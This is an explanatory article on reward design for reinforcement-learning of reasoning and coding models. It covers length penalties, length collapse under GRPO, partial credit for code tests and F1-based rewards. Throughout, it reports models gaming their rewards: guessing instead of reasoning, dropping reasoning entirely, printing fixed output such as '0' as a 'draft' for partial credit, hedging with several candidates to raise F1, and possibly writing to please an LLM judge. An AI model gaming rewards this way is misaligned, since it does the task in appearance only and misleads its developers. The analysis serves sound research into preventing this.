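Suppose a problem takes 6,000 tokens to solve properly and the limit is 4,000, so a complete solution never earns a reward. An answer given after 3,900 tokens may occasionally be right, and if it is the only success among 16 rollouts, GRPO gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Training then strongly reinforces a response that stopped before completing the solution.

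The incentive can grow if truncated responses score lower than wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong response. The −1 was a response to early tests, in which repetition made about 10% of responses extremely long. With these rewards, if three of four rollouts are overlong and the fourth finishes with a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces the wrong answer, just as a format bonus can reinforce a wrong answer in the required tags.

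They fix this by capping the advantage of wrong answers at zero and keeping that of correct answers positive. Together with a length penalty and a smaller weight on redundant reasoning, this cut the average response of a distilled 7B model from 7,591 tokens to 4,656. Accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 69.3% before training and 71.3% after ordinary GRPO.

Harsh rewards can push a model much further towards early answers. In *ExpThink* (2026), a 1.5B model that got a reward of 0 for correct but long answers learned to write very short, mostly wrong ones. Its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500. ThinkPrune and DLER also give 0 to correct answers past the limit, so a reward of 0 alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. How tight the limit is probably matters too.

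To discourage early stopping directly, *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. One of the rewards in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) similarly gives a bonus for wrong answers longer than a target. Both bring back a weakness of the cosine reward, because a model that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward for a longer wrong answer.

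### Concise or rushed

A response is concise if it leaves out text it did not need, and rushed if it stops before the answer is worked out. To tell the two apart, *The Halt Vector* (2026) interrupted the reasoning at different points on AMC competition problems and forced an answer. These answers were right 16% of the time with no reasoning and 86% at the point where the paper considers the answer worked out. That point came after about 1,650 tokens, while the median response had 4,100. Training with a length penalty trimmed only the longest responses and the median rose to 4,414, so the typical response still had plenty of text that could be cut.

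*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists related measures, such as the share of tokens a model uses to first reach the correct answer and the share of responses that are both correct and within a given length. It also lists squared accuracy divided by average length, which can favour short responses over accurate ones. For example, a model with 30% accuracy at 2,000 tokens scores higher than one with 60% accuracy at 10,000.

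The wording of the responses gives weaker evidence. After ThinkPrune, the small distilled model's responses to MATH-500 contained far fewer phrases expressing hesitation, slightly fewer expressing self-checking, and slightly more expressing computation. With DLER, wrong responses on AIME shrank from 736 steps to 131, and correct ones from 245 to 108. Much of the reduction therefore came from attempts that failed anyway, but the model may also have ended some of them too soon.

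Average accuracy can hide losses on problems that used to take long reasoning. QwQ lost 1.3 points on MATH-500 under ThinkPrune but 6.3 on AIME. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) sorted questions by how long a 4B model's reasoning had been before training. A budget of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on questions where the model had used fewer than 512 tokens, and lowered it by 5.9 points where the model had used between 2,048 and 4,095. Removing the penalty had its own drawback, since about a third of the responses then failed to finish within 4,096 tokens.

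Other results from 2026 show that it is hard to make a model keep to a stated token budget. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school problems when the prompt asked for 256 and 735 when it asked for 1,024, with the same accuracy. Intervening while the model writes can work better. *Mid-Think* (2026) controlled the length of Qwen3-14B's output without training the model, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose steadily from 86.3% at 899 tokens to 94.4% at 4,904.

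*Budget Internalization* (2026) put a sentence stating the token budget at the start of the reasoning. With a stated budget of 4,000 tokens, the untrained model's average length fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and its accuracy on AIME stayed at 76.1%. A model trained with that sentence averaged 2,500 tokens and 38.3% accuracy with the sentence present, compared with 5,600 tokens and 52.2% without it. On average it left more than a third of its budget unused, which suggests that it ended its reasoning too early, although truncation at 4,000 tokens may account for some of the lost accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the sentence shortened the trained model's responses from 10,600 tokens to 9,300 and lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 59.4%.

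## Penalties for long reasoning, and why models start to guess

A developer who sets a token limit has to choose one number in advance for easy and hard questions alike. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, has a length reward that needs no such number. It compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, give the formula as

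*length score* = 0.5 − (*length* − *shortest*) / (*longest* − *shortest*)

The shortest response in the group scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer has this score added to its reward for being correct. A wrong answer gets the score only when it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus but a long one still loses reward. The table gives the totals for a group with four different lengths, with the length score weighted at 1.

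| Length | Length score | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Among the wrong answers, the longest scores lowest, which discourages long attempts at questions the model fails. The formula also doesn't account for how much the lengths differ, so the longest response would lose just as much if all four lengths were between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens.

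Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow early training, so it first trained the model without the penalty, then applied it at a constant strength. Unlike GRPO, Moonshot's algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tried the same reward with GRPO, which does divide, on models whose solutions were already fairly short. They also tested Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward and a reward they designed themselves. The table shows average accuracy and length on five benchmarks.

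| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 39.3 | 745 | 15.9 | 697 |
| With Kimi's length score | 35.9 | 424 | 13.3 | 98 |
| With the cosine reward | 33.7 | 463 | 9.5 | 9 |
| With a conciseness score for correct answers | 42.5 | 597 | 16.4 | 425 |

A nine-token response has room only for a boxed answer. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the Llama model trained with the cosine reward scored 25.8%, about what random guessing would get. On MATH-500, which is not multiple choice, it scored 10.0%, compared with 28.8% for the model trained with the correctness reward alone. Wang and colleagues call this length collapse. In their Qwen run with the cosine reward, the training reward kept rising while the responses shrank, so the shortcut did earn the model more reward.

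The method in the last row of the table uses a separate model to score how concise a solution is. The score counts only if the answer is correct, and it counts more on easy questions and less as training goes on. When Wang and colleagues added the score to every answer, including wrong ones, the outcome reward on held-out problems fell by 9.8%. The average gain over plain GRPO on Qwen is less solid than it looks, because it comes from GPQA and the small AMC-23 set, while accuracy on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench fell by about 2 points each.

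### When a guess earns more than reasoning

The penalty's effect depends on which answers it applies to. Suppose the penalty is 0.00005 per token, and a model can either guess after 50 tokens or reason for 4,000. On a hard question, guessing gives the right answer 1% of the time and reasoning 10% of the time.

If the penalty applies to every answer, guessing has an expected reward of 0.01 − 0.0025, or 0.0075. Reasoning has an expected reward of 0.10 − 0.20, or −0.10. Training then pushes the model to guess, although reasoning is ten times as likely to succeed.

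The usual remedy is to penalize length only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) defines this reward as 1 − γ × *length* for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is the penalty per token. Guessing now has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9975, or 0.010, and reasoning has one of 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.080. The table adds an easier question, which the model solves 70% of the time in 500 tokens and 80% of the time in 4,000.

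| Question | Tokens | Chance of success | Penalty on every answer | Penalty on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 1% | 0.0075 | 0.010 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 10% | −0.10 | 0.080 |
| Easier | 500 | 70% | 0.675 | 0.68 |
| Easier | 4,000 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On the easier question, the short answer has the higher expected reward even when the penalty applies only to correct answers. If the penalty applies to every answer, the extra tokens must raise the chance of success by a fixed number of percentage points. Here 3,950 more tokens lower the reward by 0.1975, so guessing has the higher expected reward on any question where long reasoning succeeds less than about 20% of the time. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the extra tokens must multiply the chance of success by a fixed factor, here about 1.25. On the hard question, an increase from 1% to 1.25% would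 be enough. On the easier one, the factor is 1.22, so the chance of success would have to rise from 70% to more than 85%.

The correct-only penalty therefore preserves long reasoning where it multiplies a low success rate, but not where the model already does fairly well. A developer may be glad to give up 10 points of accuracy to save 3,500 tokens, but the size of the penalty determines this trade-off even if the developer hasn't considered it.

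There is also a case for penalising the length of wrong answers. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) does so on the grounds that a model should not waste tokens on problems it cannot solve at its current size. But these problems are difficult to tell from ones the model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, about 19% of groups of 16 answers will still contain only wrong ones. In those groups, GRPO applies the length penalty at full strength however small its weight, as it does with the tag bonus.

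### Eleven rewards on one small model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tried to find out which length terms cause training to collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using eleven reward designs and otherwise identical settings. Their main comparison varies one number, β, in the reward

*reward* = *correct* + 0.3 × *correct* × (1 − *length*/*limit*) − β × *wrong* × (1 − *length*/*limit*)

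Here *correct* and *wrong* are each 1 or 0, and the limit is 8,192 tokens. The total reward also includes a format reward. When β is 0, length affects the reward only for correct answers. Lee and colleagues ran that version twice. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average length in tokens. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
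|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that restricting the penalty to correct answers is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. Two problems weaken their claim about the main cause.

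One problem is that the paper contradicts itself on the sign of the length term. In the printed formula, a very short wrong answer loses β and a wrong answer at the length limit loses nothing, so longer wrong answers earn more. The theoretical analysis assumes a reward of −β × *length*, under which longer answers earn less. If Lee and colleagues trained with the printed formula, their explanation doesn't apply to these runs, and a larger β should have slowed the shortening. The run with the largest β was the last to collapse, which fits that prediction. Lee and colleagues attribute the order of collapse to early fluctuations, which is also possible with one run per setting.

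The analysis is also wrong that the advantages grow without limit as wrong answers become similar in length. The standard deviation approaches zero, but the differences between the rewards shrink at the same rate. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, as the paper's own equation shows, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9. The argument is partly right, because the advantages don't shrink either, so a difference of one token can count as much as a difference of a thousand.

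The other reward designs also make wrong answers look less decisive. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks and length on the first two.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Tokens | OlympiadBench | Tokens | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 88.8 | 5,553 | 55.3 | 9,579 | 30.0 |
| Correctness alone | 88.8 | 4,091 | 56.2 | 7,982 | 33.3 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4 | 2,255 | 33.2 | 4,767 | 10.0 |
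| Length penalty on every answer | 68.0 | 561 | 32.5 | 1,222 | 0.0 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 55.8 | 1,005 | 30.1 | 2,358 | 10.0 |
| ACOER | 88.4 | 2,134 | 55.3 | 5,177 | 36.7 |

GRPO-LEAD collapsed even though it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. The correct-only run that Lee and colleagues describe as stable lost 22 points on OlympiadBench, which left it about as weak there as the collapsed runs. These runs all had a fixed reward for making correct answers shorter. The run without any length term kept its accuracy.

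The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that steady pressure towards shorter correct answers can ruin a model under GRPO, whether or not wrong answers also have a length term. The guessing calculation is still a good reason not to penalise long wrong answers, but these runs don't isolate the effect of doing so. Only one of the five runs in the β comparison avoided collapse on MATH-500. It was one of the two with β at 0, which would happen by chance 40% of the time if β made no difference.

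The collapsed models did not earn more reward either. Applying the formula to the MATH-500 averages, without the format reward, gives roughly 1.05 for the second correct-only run at step 400 and 0.76 at step 1,200. A model that had merely found the best trade-off between accuracy and length would have stopped shortening its outputs long before step 1,200.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause, because it magnifies small differences in length when all 16 responses in a group are correct. Restricting the penalty to correct answers doesn't prevent this. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, had already abandoned GRPO for this reason. In their trials, responses shortened very rapidly, and training optimized length at the expense of accuracy.

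Lee and colleagues' own design, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), changes the length bonus during training:

- Wrong answers get no length term.
- The bonus measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers, set at 85% of that average and never below 512 tokens.
- The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by at least 2 points over 100 steps.

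(As printed, the formula for the bonus takes the logarithm of a negative number for any correct answer more than about 2% longer than average, so the code presumably limits it.)

ACOER cut response length on MATH-500 by 62% with almost no change in overall accuracy, but accuracy on the hardest of the benchmark's five levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 30. These results come from a single run of a small model, and a single run with the simpler correct-only reward also looked stable on MATH-500, so it is unclear whether ACOER prevents collapse or happened to avoid it.

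### Reasoning that disappears

Ling and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their reward is 0 for a wrong answer and, for a correct one,

*reward* = 1 + α / √*length*

The square root makes the incentive to be brief weaker for longer responses. With α at 4, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but the difference between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens is only 0.008. Since models tend to write more on harder questions, the reward encourages brevity most on easy ones, without anyone having to label questions by difficulty.

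Two distilled DeepSeek models were trained on grade-school problems from GSM8K. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, went from 1,629 tokens per GSM8K problem to 218, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. Only 26 of its 1,319 GSM8K responses still had a thinking section, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH-500 and all 30 on AIME 2024. The model sometimes still reasoned in responses without a thinking section. In one 54-token example, it adds two amounts, subtracts the sum from a target and gives the right answer.

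A stronger penalty eventually did serious damage. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7B model at three strengths.

| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1 / 218 | 91.3 / 1,906 | 55.7 / 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9 / 139 | 88.5 / 1,362 | 50.7 / 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6 / 133 | 78.9 / 816 | 42.3 / 7,242 |

Between 8 and 10, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped by almost 10 points. Ling and colleagues explain such drops with a threshold: once answers become shorter than the model needs at its level of ability, accuracy falls sharply. The threshold differs between models, so a strength that works for one says little about another. (Their main results for the smaller model combine two strengths. At the strength behind its GSM8K and AIME scores, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 81.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 82.9%.)

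A model can stop reasoning even without a length penalty if guessing earns enough reward. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would do better, with rewards for the right choice and the right format. Late in training, the responses became extremely long and the rewards dropped. Then the output fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, and the rewards recovered to about their earlier level. A blind guess between two options is right half the time, so reasoning has to improve accuracy a good deal before it makes much difference to the reward.

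The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* tracks the same decline in a commercial setting. Its model predicts a shopper's next search query from their recent activity. Many answers are acceptable, so the developers score quality between 0 and 1, partly with a language-model judge. They compared six reward designs, starting from the same model each time.

| Length term | Quality (%) | Median reasoning tokens | Outputs with explicit reasoning (%) |
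|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 62 | 97.0 |
| Penalty whatever the quality | 64.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Penalty on good outputs above a fixed budget | 74.0 | 42 | 97.4 |
| The same, with a budget for each input | 75.2 | 24 | 97.0 |
| The same, with self-adjusting strength | 75.7 | 20 | 97.6 |
| The same, multiplied into the quality score | 78.6 | 14 | 98.5 |

The penalty in the second row eventually eliminated the reasoning. Earlier in training, quality stood at 72.8% with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, which might have seemed efficient to a developer who stopped there. Once the reasoning had disappeared, the queries read well but had little to do with the shopper. The score for expression was 0.81, higher than without a length penalty, while the score for grounding in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.76 to 0.39.

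The later designs apply the penalty only to outputs that pass a quality threshold, and only to tokens beyond a budget. The budget for each input is based on the shorter good outputs the model has just produced for it. If there are fewer than two good outputs, the length term is turned off. The last design multiplies the quality score by a discount, so that brevity can't make up for poor quality. The recovery from 64.8% to 74.0% is strong evidence that the quality condition helps. The further rise to 78.6% is harder to interpret, because the judge's scores were also part of the training reward, so the model may have learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

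### Penalties that depend on the question

Many adaptive penalties assume that harder questions need longer reasoning. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested this by sampling 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models and comparing long and short responses to the same question. On questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses, or slightly below it, and fell as responses got longer or shorter. On easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length.

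Grouping questions by success rate partly explains this pattern. On questions with a success rate below 25%, accuracy can't change by many percentage points, yet a rise from 1% to 10% would be decisive under a length penalty that applies only to correct answers. The study also compares lengths that the models chose themselves, so it provides little evidence about what happens when training forces a model to shorten a 4,000-token solution to 50 tokens.

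A length penalty can also fail in ways other than making models guess. He and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on every answer, subtracting its length as a share of the maximum. The 4B model's responses became shorter at first but later grew again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer. They suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, leaving incoherent text.

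Developers have tried several ways of making the penalty depend on how well the model is doing:

- The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), as Pan and colleagues describe it, estimates each question's difficulty from the share of correct rollouts and penalises length more on easy questions. Tan and colleagues also scale their length reward by the number of correct rollouts.
- GRPO-λ applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers. According to the survey of post-training methods by Wang and colleagues, its purpose is to prevent the sudden early loss of accuracy that length penalties tend to cause.
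- ASRR, one of the methods that Zhu and Li compare, starts penalising length once a group's accuracy reaches a set level, and more strongly the further accuracy rises above it.
- Short-RL uses Kimi's length score for correct answers only. It switches the score off when accuracy falls too far below its best level so far, and treats all answers close to the shortest one alike.

*Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, the Short-RL paper, reports much shorter responses in four settings, with the same or better performance. Commercial developers use similar rules. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a length reward that applies only to correct answers. The reward's size is capped, and its weight adapts during training so that the penalty doesn't fade too soon.

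With GRPO, scaling a penalty down in a group where every answer is wrong does not have the same effect as switching it off. The short-answer tolerance in Short-RL addresses a related weakness by preventing a difference of a few tokens from determining which correct answer training reinforces.

He and colleagues' own method, CARE, makes no assumption about difficulty. For each question, it sorts 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight:

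*reward* = *correct* + *direction* × *length* / *maximum length*

The direction is −1 if the shorter half did better, +1 if the longer half did better, and 0 if they tied. Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong always tie, so they get no length term. The model is therefore not pushed to guess on questions it never solves, or to keep shortening answers that are already right. The table compares CARE with other rewards by average accuracy and tokens on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH-500 and HMMT 2026, another mathematics competition.

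| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.1 / 11,586 | 52.7 / 11,078 | 52.9 / 11,200 |
| Correctness alone | 41.2 / 9,049 | 54.8 / 7,767 | 58.6 / 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3 / 9,862 | 54.9 / 7,389 | 58.8 / 8,292 |
| DAST | 38.6 / 11,938 | 44.1 / 11,811 | 57.0 / 9,350 |
| CARE | 43.8 / 8,154 | 57.4 / 6,907 | 59.6 / 7,707 |

ALP did about as well as the plain correctness reward here, or slightly better. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, training with ALP collapsed, and reward and length fell together. The Qwen3 models could already reason at length before this training, which may have made them less prone to collapse.

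DAST sets a larger token budget for harder questions and gives wrong answers a higher reward as their length approaches the budget. Training with DAST left the 4B model less accurate than before and its responses no shorter. Zhu and Li list DAST as a method for a different algorithm, one that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, so the comparison may understate how well it can work.

CARE had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens at all three sizes, but its signal is noisy. When He and colleagues recomputed the direction from a random eight of the 16 rollouts, a direction of +1 or −1 stayed the same only about 74% of the time. The length term is also large. When longer answers are doing better, a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens earns 0.98, close to the 1.08 for a correct answer of 500 tokens. This is similar to the cosine reward's incentive to pad answers.

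Training on correctness alone accounts for between 74% and 81% of the tokens that CARE saved in this comparison, probably because training cut responses off at 6,144 tokens. Lee and colleagues' run without a length term also shortened its responses, by 26% on MATH-500. A length penalty that appears to halve a model's reasoning may therefore have caused only part of the reduction, and a fair test compares training with the penalty to the same training without it.

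## Partial credit for code tests and multi-part answers

Partial credit gives some reward to wrong answers. Developers use it on hard tasks, where every rollout in a group may fail. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from such a group, even if one program passed nine tests out of ten. If the reward is the share of tests passed, that program gets 0.9 and training reinforces it.

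Partial credit helps only if outputs that earn more of it are closer to a full solution. Otherwise the model may learn to produce outputs that reliably earn part of the reward instead of full solutions.

### Programs that pass some of the tests

Partial credit is easy to add for programming tasks because the checker already runs each test separately. Suppose a program that handles only the easy cases always passes 70% of the tests. An attempt at the full algorithm passes all the tests half the time, but the other half of the time it has a bug and passes only 20%. The table gives the average reward for each strategy.

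| Strategy | Share of tests passed | All or nothing | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases only | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Full algorithm | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

GRPO turns this difference into a training signal. In a group with two easy-case programs, one successful attempt and one failed attempt, rewarding the share of tests passed gives each easy-case program an advantage of 0.17. The successful attempt gets 1.22 and the failed one gets −1.57, so the two average −0.17. With the all-or-nothing reward, each easy-case program gets −0.58 and the two attempts average 0.58.

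The squared reward comes from *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on competitive programming. It is the square of the fraction of tests a program passes before its first failure, so later tests are worth more than early ones. If the easy tests come first, squaring is just enough to favour the full algorithm in this example. If the easy tests made up 75% of the total, a program that passed only those would earn 0.56 and again have the higher reward.

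### DeepCoder's all-or-nothing reward

In April 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues at the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepCoder-14B, an open model for programming. During training, they rewarded it only for programs that passed every sampled test within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from using tricks that would earn partial credit, such as printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem.

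An all-or-nothing reward depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If they are too easy, an incomplete program gets the full reward. If one test is faulty, a correct program gets nothing, whereas with partial credit it would lose only a small share. Luo and colleagues therefore kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests. Each problem also needed at least five tests, and if it had many, the reward used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*.

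DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 53.0% for the distilled DeepSeek model it started from. The starting model was already strong, and Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* reports that the team filtered some of the training problems by difficulty beforehand. Groups of sampled solutions with no successes were therefore probably less of a problem than they would be for a weaker model.

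### Comparing the two rewards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained models with each reward and kept the other settings the same. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives the percentage of 403 held-out problems that the models solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 16 attempts.

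| Starting model and algorithm | One attempt, all tests | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all tests | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

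With one attempt per problem, partial credit made little difference except on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score by 2.2 points. With 16 attempts, models trained with partial credit solved seven to nine fewer problems in all four comparisons. Each gap is small, but chance is a less likely explanation when all four are in the same direction.

Partial credit sped up early training with GRPO. The effect was weaker with RLOO, possibly because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. By the end, the GRPO runs on the distilled DeepSeek model had learned to solve nearly the same training problems, differing on only 97 of 3,521.

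Mistral had found a similar trade-off with a 24-billion-parameter model while developing *Magistral*. Training discarded data when the responses to a problem all received the same reward, and partial credit cut the amount discarded by two-thirds. But after 250 steps, the model trained with partial credit scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its responses had lengthened more slowly.

### Why more tests passed can mean less progress

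Li and colleagues then examined what the model learns from partial credit on problems it can't yet solve. They took 392 problems on which every rollout had failed at least one test, but for which DeepSeek-R1 could supply a full solution. For each problem, they made one small update from the group's rewards and measured whether the full solution became more likely. On average, its probability hardly changed, because increases from some rollouts largely cancelled out decreases from others.

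In one of these problems, a program must replace each entry of a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries together and divided by each one. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers became too large. Another program used a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a bug. Partial credit reinforced the slow program and discouraged the buggy one, which needed only a small fix.

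DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those with a deeper flaw, such as the wrong algorithm. Both kinds were present for 318 of the 392 problems. In 36.5% of these 318, the best-scoring deeply flawed program passed more tests than the best repairable one. In 57.4% of all 392, at least one deeply flawed program had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. These figures depend on the model's judgement. The sorting also treats a program as deeply flawed if its core algorithm differs from the reference solution's, although some problems have several good algorithms.

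*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that tests differ in difficulty and should be weighted differently. When Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, the distilled DeepSeek model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16 attempts, no better than with equal weights. Using partial credit for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

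### Programs that only have to run

Partial credit does more damage when a program can earn it without addressing the problem. *Agnostics* (2025), on training models in less common programming languages, tested a reward of 0.2 for Lua programs that ran without errors but gave a wrong output, and kept the reward of 1 for programs that passed every test.

During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. Qwen3-4B often labeled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that printed fixed text such as "0" instead of solving the problem. On held-out problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, two models trained with the partial reward scored 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without it. On LiveCodeBench problems, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%, but this gap is less certain because other runs without the partial reward scored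 as low as 19.9%.

When real attempts often crashed, printing "0" earned more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. If an attempt is correct 10% of the time, runs with a wrong output 30% of the time and crashes otherwise, it earns 0.16 on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale. A program gets 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. Only the last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The scale reflects common failures, such as crashes and missing output, and should give a very weak model something to learn from. But a program that only prints "0" would earn at least 0.6, three times as much as a serious attempt that crashes.

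### Answers scored by word overlap

Models that answer questions with the help of a search engine often learn from short reference answers. An exact-match reward is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. It gives nothing for "President Barack Obama" when the reference is "Barack Obama". F1, a score for word overlap, gives partial credit in such cases. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines it, after removing capitals and punctuation, as

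*precision* = *shared words* / *words in the answer*

*recall* = *shared words* / *words in the reference*

*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

The longer name has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8.

F1 also rewards hedging. Suppose the correct answer is either Lyon or Nice, with equal probability. Naming one city scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Answering "Lyon, Nice" scores 0.67 whichever city is correct, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. "Lyon or Nice" scores only 0.5, because "or" counts as a word. With exact match, naming both cities scores 0.

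For one-word answers, adding a second candidate raises the expected F1 whenever it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. With three equally likely candidates, the expected F1 is 0.33 for naming one, 0.44 for naming two and 0.5 for naming all three. If the reward were recall alone, extra candidates would never lower it.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared F1 and exact match as rewards using Search-R1, a method for training models to search. Over the first 250 steps, answers were 18% longer on average with the F1 reward than with exact match. Training with F1 was also much less stable. The model trained on exact match ended up with higher scores on both exact match and F1. The extra length is consistent with hedging, but it could also come from including a title or a middle name.

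Other experiments favour F1. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B gave longer responses and better final results with F1 than with exact match, possibly because exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. *ZeroSearch* (2025) switched to F1 because its model, trained with what the paper calls exact match, wrote very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. A strict comparison would give such answers no credit, so the checker presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. F1 discourages long answers because every extra word lowers precision, but it still gives partial credit to an answer that names two likely candidates.

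A format reward can be given only when F1 is zero, instead of being added to F1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward equal to F1 when the answer shares any words with the reference. If it shares none, a response in the right format gets 0.1. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gets 0.5, whatever its format. But a 39-word answer that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of only 0.05, so it earns less than a well-formatted answer that is completely wrong.

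### Matching a reference list of tool calls

When a task requires several tool calls, developers can compare the model's calls with a reference list. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 20 simulated services, such as banking, email and travel booking. Part of the reward is coverage, the share of reference steps that the model carries out in a valid order. A call matches a step if it uses the right tool and includes all the required argument names, even if the values are wrong.

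Coverage is a form of recall, so it gives a model a reason to make extra calls. Each one may match a missing step, and a useless call leaves coverage unchanged. Abdelaziz and colleagues added a penalty for calls beyond a budget:

*penalty* = −0.5 × max(0, *calls* − *budget*) / *budget*

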